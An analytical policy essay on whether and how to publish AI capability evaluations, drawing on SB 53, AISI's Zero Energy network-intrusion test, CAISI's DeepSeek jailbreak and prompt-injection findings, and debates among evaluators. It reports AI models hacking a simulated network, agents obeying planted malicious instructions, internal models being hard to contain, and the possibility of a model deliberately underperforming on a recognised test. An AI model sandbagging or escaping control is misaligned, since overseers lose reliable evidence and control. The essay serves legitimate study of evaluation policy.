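SB 53 is partly a way of gathering evidence for later laws. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies reveal more of what they know.

Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models, which Kolt and colleagues give as an example of regulators knowing too little about the technology. By contrast, the text of SB 53 cites a public report to the governor and testimony at hearings, both of which described advances in AI that could pose catastrophic risks.

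Confidential reports would probably not have informed lawmakers as well as published ones. California's officials may pass incident reports to their own legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but legislators in Illinois or Britain have no such access and must rely on what developers and testers publish. Legislators also have to justify a law to voters and to the companies it restricts, which is hard to do with confidential evidence.

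### Who needed the Zero Energy results?

AISI's 1 December report on OpenAI's Astra models helps show what publication adds, because several groups used the results at different times. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, as Constantin reports, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

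AISI also listed reasons for caution, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out. No security team was watching the network, so the test can't show whether the models would escape notice in a real company. The network was smaller than most and had no cloud systems. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. But AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

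OpenAI could use AISI's test results without waiting for publication. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model on 17 November with tighter safeguards for the riskier kinds of security help. Any influence the results had on those safeguards came two weeks before the public saw them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the network's design, could also have learned the results privately.

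On the day AISI published its assessment, the NCSC issued a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

The NCSC could have given this advice without mentioning a test. Martin (2026) recalls in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in June the intelligence agencies of Britain, the United States and three allies had warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued security updates at record rates, but they had other reasons to, including the many flaws that AI tools were finding. It is therefore hard to tell how much a warning achieves, with or without published evidence. But a security manager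 asking for money can make a stronger case with a named test than with an official's general concern, because a sceptical finance director can look up a claim such as "A model broke into a network with standard protections for $168".

The details also help readers avoid exaggerating the danger. Thesis9 points out that some news stories contrasted the model's best time of five hours with the five months that people had spent, but people spent those months building the network, not attacking it. To correct this mistake, readers need the full report, not just the fact that the model passed.

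Published results also let outsiders check what a developer says about its models. OpenAI had rated both Astra models as Critical for hacking, the top level in its safety framework, and results from AISI, a government body, support that rating. If OpenAI had chosen a lower rating, customers and critics could have used the published results to challenge it.

The following table extends the comparison to some other uses:

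| Use | Would a private report have been enough? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI chooses safeguards before launching GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes |
| The NCSC decides to issue a warning | Yes |
| Companies and hospitals judge how exposed they are | No, because there are too many to brief in secret |
| Customers and critics check OpenAI's Critical rating | No |
| American officials warn banks about Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, since Anthropic had already briefed the government |
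| Lawmakers elsewhere decide whether to copy California | No |
| The makers of Firefox find and fix flaws with Mythos Preview | They needed the model itself, not a report on it |

In *2028*, a policy paper published in May, Anthropic (2026) says that access to Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Some of the benefits that people credit to openness about AI capabilities come from giving defenders access to the AI, and would remain even if nobody published scores.

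AISI has also published estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which defenders can use without knowing which developer is ahead. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and criminals can strip out its safeguards. In 2025, AISI found that these models were 6 to 10 months behind in its hacking tests, and it has since found smaller gaps. A hospital can use the gap as a rough estimate of how long it has before attackers get a model without safeguards that hacks as well as today's best. AISI warns that the estimate may not hold for the latest advances, such as Mythos Preview.

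### Official tests that became a contest

Governments have their own interest in who is ahead. In autumn 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

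CAISI also tested the models' safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique (a way to get around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, which is a risk for a government department that wants an agent to read its email.

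American officials presented the report mainly as a victory. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American AI dominated, that DeepSeek was far behind, and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI later examined Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and again compared the two countries, judging the model to be the most capable from China so far but still behind the leading American ones.

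Anthropic's *2028* then used CAISI's result to argue for changes in national policy. It cites the 94% and 8% figures as evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, and adds that an independent assessment of a later Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, found a similar pattern in weapons-related requests. It recommends stricter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on American ones. Anthropic hopes these measures will give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

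The paper's case for a large American lead resembles the 2013 model of AI races. Anthropic argues that if the United States and China are close, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. But in the 2013 model, a leader that learns it is ahead takes more precautions. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead and proposed widening the gap, a response the model doesn't include. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

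CAISI's evaluation probably didn't change American policy much, because three successive administrations have restricted chip exports to China. It gave a new argument to people who already supported the restrictions. The 94% figure is also less alarming than it looks, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and a determined criminal could remove their refusals without using a jailbreak.

Chinese reactions can support the same argument. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. Anthropic quoted the remark in *2028* to show how much was at stake. One side's published result alarmed someone on the other side, and that alarm became a reason for the first side to press on. This is evidence of heated language on both sides, but neither the remark nor the paper shows that anyone spent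 more or tested less as a result.

CAISI could have kept most of the public benefit while putting less emphasis on the contest between countries. Buyers need information about how easily an attacker can hijack a model more than they need an official announcement about which country is winning.

### Agreements need a way to check

Competitors that agree to slow down need to know about each other's progress. If cheating stays hidden for too long, restraint breaks down, as it does in the models of longer races.

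Checking on a rival is harder with AI than it was with weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI as they can planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often misleading. Governments may therefore disagree about the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues mainly worry that such misjudgements could lead to war. They could also undo an agreement to slow down, since each side might sincerely believe that it was losing ground by complying.

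Public leaderboards don't solve the problem, because they cover only released models and use tests the two sides never agreed on. National institutes would also struggle to win a rival country's trust. A Chinese negotiator who remembers how American officials presented the DeepSeek results would have reason to doubt that CAISI is neutral.

The information doesn't have to be public, though. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, agree not to train models beyond a certain level of hacking ability until their safeguards pass a test. An inspector they both trust visits each company every month, tests its strongest internal models, and tells the other company only whether the limit has been kept. Neither company learns the other's score, and customers have no scores to rank them by. The inspector would also need to see records of computing power, because a company could hide a model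 from the inspector.

The reciprocal sharing that Kolt and colleagues propose could be a starting point, and it would give developers a reason to take part. They admit that it is hard to separate information rivals may see from information only governments should see. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safety measure that may also make the model more capable.

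### When the strongest models stay internal

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than the ones on sale, which staff had found hard to contain or control in tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

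SB 53's public disclosure requirements largely don't apply to a model that a developer keeps internal. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for use. Giving an evaluator access does not count. Anthropic almost certainly had to publish something when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, though the law requires much less than 200 pages. It would not have had to publish a report if it had kept the model for its own staff.

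California would still receive confidential summaries every three months, but Anthropic recently went from one model to the next in less time than that. The law also lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule.

Network defenders learned about the Astra models' abilities within weeks of their release. If OpenAI had never released the models and AISI had never tested them, the public would not have had this warning. Defenders might have learned of such abilities only when a less careful developer sold a similar model or someone stole one. Customers would have been safer from misuse of the unreleased models in the meantime, but OpenAI could still have used them to speed up its own research.

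Secrecy also might not calm rivals. Every competitor learned from the Axios report that much stronger models existed, and that kind of news encourages investment. The report gave the public almost no detail about what those models could do, so competitors could assume the worst, as American generals did about Soviet missiles.

Developers can let governments test unreleased models. AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and could do the same with a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. AISI would need OpenAI's cooperation, or a law requiring OpenAI to cooperate.

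### Five ways to disclose

An assessment can push rivals to race by revealing their rank ("rank"), proving that something is possible ("proof"), or putting scores in front of customers and investors ("publicity"). The table uses these labels to compare five ways of handling a result.

| Design | Who learns what | Routes it closes | Benefit it loses | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone learns the scores, the test conditions and the order of developers | None | None | Readers may work out details that the publisher removed |
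| Delayed publication | The developer and the government learn the result at once, and everyone else months later | Weakens rank and publicity, since the order may have changed; only postpones proof | Early warning | Staff talk, or the model goes on sale and others test it |
| Threshold result without a score | Everyone learns that a model has passed a danger level | Most of rank and some of publicity; leaves proof open | The cost of an attack, the test's limits and the means to check the claim | Customers run their own tests and publish the scores |
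| Report to governments only | Officials learn the details; rivals and the public learn nothing | All three, while the secret holds | Evidence for defenders, and outside checks on developers and officials | Officials issue warnings or boast, or staff talk |
| No ranking across developers | Everyone learns what each model can do, but evaluators publish no order | Some of rank and publicity; leaves proof open | Easy comparison for buyers and regulators | Readers line up separate reports on the same test |

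Delaying publication works badly for results about hacking. If AISI had waited three months after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, defenders would have learned about the risk in mid-February. A delay makes more sense for results that outsiders don't have to act on quickly, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research. Even then, competitors that had agreed to slow down would need the information sooner, through a private channel.

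OpenAI's early statement that Astra might have reached the Critical level was close to a threshold result. OpenAI added that it had stepped up testing of its safeguards and security. The public got a useful warning, but rivals also learned that a model with such abilities might exist. Vaguer feedback did not measurably reduce bids in the Abu Dhabi experiment, so publishing only a threshold result withholds a good deal of useful detail for an uncertain reduction in racing.

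Reporting only to governments does the most to keep information from rivals, but the public would have to trust officials to test carefully and to speak up when necessary. The reaction to CAISI's DeepSeek results shows that officials may have their own reasons for choosing what to announce. Deciding which governments to tell is also difficult, because British hospitals gain little from a secret report to the US government, and a report sent to dozens of governments would probably leak.

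Defenders lose very little when assessments are published without a ranking. The manager of a hospital network needs to know what the best model available to an attacker can do, not whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the better hacking model. AISI's Zero Energy report happens not to rank developers, because all three models tested came from OpenAI. But in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI says it expects to test models from other developers too, and readers will then be able to compare them.

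In April, AISI published a chart showing that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The chart also included several OpenAI models. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 later in the spring, journalists wrote about the result as a contest between two companies, as in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

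AISI could keep companies from advertising its results as wins by publishing only the best result and not naming the developer. It would report that at least one model on the market can break into a network like the one tested, and give the cost and conditions. Defenders would still get nearly all of the warning. The public wouldn't know which company to hold responsible, but AISI could reduce that problem by naming companies in a separate report on safeguards.

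Evaluators can also disclose different information in different ways. SB 53, for example, makes risk summaries public at release but keeps reports on internal use confidential. Evaluators could publish hacking results quickly and without a ranking, and send measurements of internal models and research speed to governments or an inspector instead. Rivals would still learn from the hacking results that such abilities are possible. Only secrecy would prevent that, and the abilities of a model on sale would probably not stay secret for long.

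## Expert judgement: the argument for sharing results and its critics

People who design evaluations have argued for years about how much to publish. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, argued for sharing what AI systems can and can't do. The center's evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR), had asked him to write down his views. He said he spoke only for himself and that his post was not a complete or convincing argument.

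### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano's main worry was that people would underestimate AI. A developer that underestimates its model may protect it too loosely or wrongly assume it can't tell a test from real use. He thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent, though he admitted this was hard to quantify.

Christiano accepted that sharing results would speed up AI development by attracting investment and showing researchers what to improve. But he argued that people who build language models already know roughly what their models can do, so published results mostly inform everybody else. He added that the most eager developers were pushing so hard that they were running short of chips and trained researchers, so more enthusiasm would not have helped them much. He expected government policy and companies' own safety policies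 to respond more strongly to clear evidence.

He also argued that slower progress later would partly make up for faster progress now, because developers would use up the easy improvements sooner. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) would slow it by half a day later, though he was open to anything from zero to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. On those guesses, the half-day gained later would be worth about as much as the day lost now, but without any later slowdown the whole day would be lost.

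Overall, Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration, but called this a "wild guess". None of these figures comes from a measurement.

They also concern how fast AI advances as a whole, not whether rivals cut their safety effort. In the earlier invented example, Birch cut its safety testing partly because of Alder's published score, even though the best AI in the world got no better. Christiano's ratio leaves out this kind of harm.

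One reader of his post worried that developers would compete for the best result on ARC Evals' tests, and suggested publishing only the best performance on each task, without the results of individual models. The team replied that it had so far published only how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. The team, now called METR, has since moved away from that caution and publishes a time horizon for each model by name.

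### What 30 specialists thought

Later in 2023, Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, planned to pay for better measurements of what language models can do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner, but thought the benefits would outweigh that. But she was wary of the "unilateralist's curse", in which one over-optimistic person goes ahead with something most informed people would have stopped, so she surveyed 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI.

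| Overall view of the plan | People |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Did not reply | 17 |

Even if everyone who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 supporters would have been a narrow majority of the 47. But many supporters were not enthusiastic. About 37% of those who replied said their first instinct was to feel torn or find the question complicated.

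Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered that he had no idea. He agreed that people probably needed to see what AI could do, but feared that evaluations would miss the real problems and give a false sense of security. He wrote that even a good evaluation might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for handling dangerous abilities once they appeared. He would have preferred the effort to go into hard limits on capabilities. Another respondent, Jonathan Uesato, was in favour and felt surer about dangerous capability evaluations than about measuring general usefulness.

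A commenter objected that someone independent should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose whom to ask, and began her email by saying she wanted to launch the programme. The survey was not anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason not to object. Cotra disclosed that ARC Evals could not apply for the money because she was married to Christiano. She has since joined METR and, according to 80,000 Hours, helped lead its study of AI agents inside four companies.

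The survey is reasonable evidence that few people in this small field wanted to stop better measurement in 2023. It is weak evidence about racing because Cotra asked about paying for measurements, not whether a public ranking would make developers less careful.

### Do outsiders learn more than developers?

Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, used to think that safety research moved at its own fixed pace, so that anything that sped up AI left less time for it. She told 80,000 Hours in June 2025 that she now thought safety work also speeds up when more people realise what AI can do.

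Suppose safety researchers need 24 months to prepare for a dangerous ability that will arrive in 20, so they will be four months late. Now suppose published results bring the ability forward to 18 months, but also attract enough people and money to make safety research 50% faster. The researchers then need only 16 months and finish two months early. If the research becomes only 5% faster, they will be almost five months late, which is worse than if the results had not been published.

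Barnes expects publication to help safety more than capabilities because developers generally seem to know METR's results already and are happy to show such results to investors and potential recruits. She thinks it would be prideful to assume that METR's ten or so researchers are speeding up companies worth billions. If they were, she says, METR should be able to sell its tests for very large sums. She concedes that developers outside the top three might learn something.

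LM Arena's records fit her view, since developers' next models showed no detectable response to a rival's strength. But experienced people can misjudge AI too. In *47* (2026), an interview on the AXRP podcast, METR researcher David Rein described a randomised trial in which AI tools slowed open-source programmers down by 20% on average, although they badly misjudged the effect. He added that METR's own staff disagree about how good current systems are. The programmers didn't work for AI developers, but the trial is a reason to doubt that using AI every day is enough to know what it can do.

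Outsiders may learn less than Christiano hoped if the published measure is poor. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon chart has become a leading indicator of AI progress even though its design isn't good enough for that role.

Investors are outsiders too, as a contributor to METR's tasks points out in *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay expressing regret about the work. In January 2026, two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, cited METR's chart and called the performance of long-running agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". The essay concludes that the chart has probably drawn more money into AI and increased the risk. Christiano could therefore be right that outsiders learn the most but wrong about the effect of publishing, if the outsiders who act on the results are mainly investors.

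Sequoia's partners assumed that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. Rein's best guess that month, held with very low confidence, was that they double every four months, or grow eightfold a year. If he was right, Sequoia, one of the chart's most influential readers, was still underestimating the trend.

It is harder to show that the chart sped up AI progress. A reader of *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* pointed out that METR released the chart in March 2025, too late to affect the models it described. According to Rein, METR's staff drew a first version in December 2024, using only that year's models, and already found a doubling time of four months. Progress on this measure therefore sped up before the chart was public, and Rein saw no clear sign of a further speed-up by the start of 2026.

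But it might have slowed if nobody had published the chart. The essay compares it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore said in 2000 that his law had become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies invested enough to keep up with the curve.

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, proposed a way to test whether the chart mainly drove investment. If it did, companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents, customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and developers would set target horizons in their roadmaps. The employee saw none of this, and a commenter who appeared to work for a leading developer said that outsiders exaggerate how much developers care about benchmarks. Both had an interest in saying so, and the test would miss money that reached developers through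 investors like Sequoia.

### Do governments respond to clear evidence?

Guthmann's *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026) started a forum debate in February about whether benchmarks do more good than harm. Michael Dickens replied that safety researchers raise concerns about alarming results, but people with real power ignore them. He cited Anthropic and OpenAI, which had released models that might have crossed the companies' own thresholds for weapons risks. Nick Laing thought only an obvious leap in ability or an accident that affected the public would raise the alarm.

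Dickens's view looked too pessimistic less than two months later, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview and American officials warned banks about it. Laing's prediction has held up better, because those officials were reacting to a leap in hacking ability that anyone could understand. The Senate testimony from METR's president also dealt with a real incident, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's pauses in training were also responses to dangerous behaviour rather than to a benchmark score.

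Soares's fear that nobody would know how to react has proved partly right. Developers have paused, which is more than he expected evaluations to achieve, but they decided when to pause and can resume whenever they choose.

Published tests may also help lawmakers. California's governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Barnes thinks one obstacle was the lack of established evaluations, which let opponents argue that the requirements were vague and might be costly. That argument is harder to make if somebody has already done a test and published what it cost. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought lobbying by rich companies was a better explanation, since the final version of the bill asked for very little. California passed SB 53 a year later, but that doesn't settle the disagreement, because the new law was also less demanding than SB 1047.

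Funding for safety has also grown, as Barnes's argument requires. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is a lot for a nonprofit that had about ten researchers a year earlier, but very little compared with what developers spend. Nobody knows how much of the money came from donors who had seen METR's published results.

### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

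Christiano's half-day estimate depended on agents being neglected. He pictured companies spending billions on larger models and perhaps only millions on agents, which would leave many easy improvements for later. He noted that across all kinds of progress, a speedup now must cause no later slowdown on average, because speeding everything up by a day brings the future a day closer.

Agents are no longer neglected, as OpenAI's heavy use of them in its own research shows. A published result that speeds up work on agents by a day now would probably slow later progress by much less than half a day. Christiano could still have been right in 2023, since developers may have used up the easy improvements earlier than they otherwise would have.

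AI's growing role in AI research is a bigger problem for the estimate. If a better model helps to build the next one sooner, a day gained now may lead to further gains. Christiano considered whether progress builds momentum and thought that the previous ten years of AI were evidence against this. He wrote before METR tentatively credited AI assistance with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. That finding makes the repayment argument much less convincing than it was in 2023.

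Barnes gives another reason not to fear some acceleration. Computing power gets cheaper every year whatever AI developers do. If dangerous abilities appear while chips are scarce, only a few companies can use them, and progress beyond that point is slower. If the same abilities appear later, many more people may be able to afford them. This argument is stronger, though it shows only that early discovery is better than late, and doesn't show that rivals will be careful.

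Christiano also considered agents a relatively safe kind of AI, because they work through steps that people can read. Some readers doubted this would last, since training that rewards only the final result might make the steps less readable. By June 2025 Barnes saw early signs of that in ten samples of reasoning that OpenAI had published. They contained odd shorthand and half-sentences, though she could still roughly follow the reasoning.

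She also worried that a model might recognise a METR test it had read about online and deliberately do badly, though she thought this unlikely at the time. If it happened, publishing test details would make later results less reliable, and a score that was too low might reassure readers.

### The dispute over secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, backed Cotra's plan in 2023. But he also used to think openness in developing AGI was bad, because it would start an intense race that a careless or power-hungry developer might win. He explains why he changed his mind in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He now expects rivals to race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't.

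Kokotajlo argues that if a company trains AGI in secret, perhaps a few dozen people will have to judge whether it is safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials will decide which warnings to take seriously. Those people could make a catastrophic mistake or use the AI to seize power. He proposes that developers keep a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) secure but tell the public what the latest systems can do. Once a model reached a set score, its developer would publish its best internal results and its argument that the model is safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access.

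One commenter replied that such disclosures would greatly speed up competitors. The commenter argued that American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn a lot from the disclosures. Competitors could use the results to see which research directions work and to raise very large sums, and if they had access to the models, they could train their own on the outputs.

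Another commenter answered that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while the public knows less and can dismiss rumours as hype unless a credible source confirms them. The commenter thought the important question was whether companies would spend more on safety if their rivals were further behind.

The first commenter accepted that transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but argued that ideally careful companies would learn from reckless ones, not the other way round. If careful companies also guard their secrets better, a rule that forces every company to disclose may make them reveal the most.

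The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that rivals don't always race as hard as they can. Companies that can slow down could presumably also speed up, so what they know about their rivals may matter more than Kokotajlo assumed. He also guessed that companies usually announced a new ability three to nine months after it first existed, but Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos only six weeks before the company published its results. Still, his broader worry looks better founded after the November reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models they haven't released.

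The two sides disagree less about publishing test results than about what else might be published with them. A score alone gives rivals little to copy, though it can still help them raise money. ARC Evals made a similar distinction in METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, which warns that publishing its methods in full could make harmful abilities easier to develop. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* also calls for more transparency about unreleased models without asking developers to share everything.

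METR tried such a compromise in the study Cotra helped lead, which asked whether AI agents inside the four companies could start operating beyond their developers' control. METR published its conclusions and stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to those conclusions. Readers can therefore see how much an outside evaluator thought the missing details mattered, though they can't check the details themselves.
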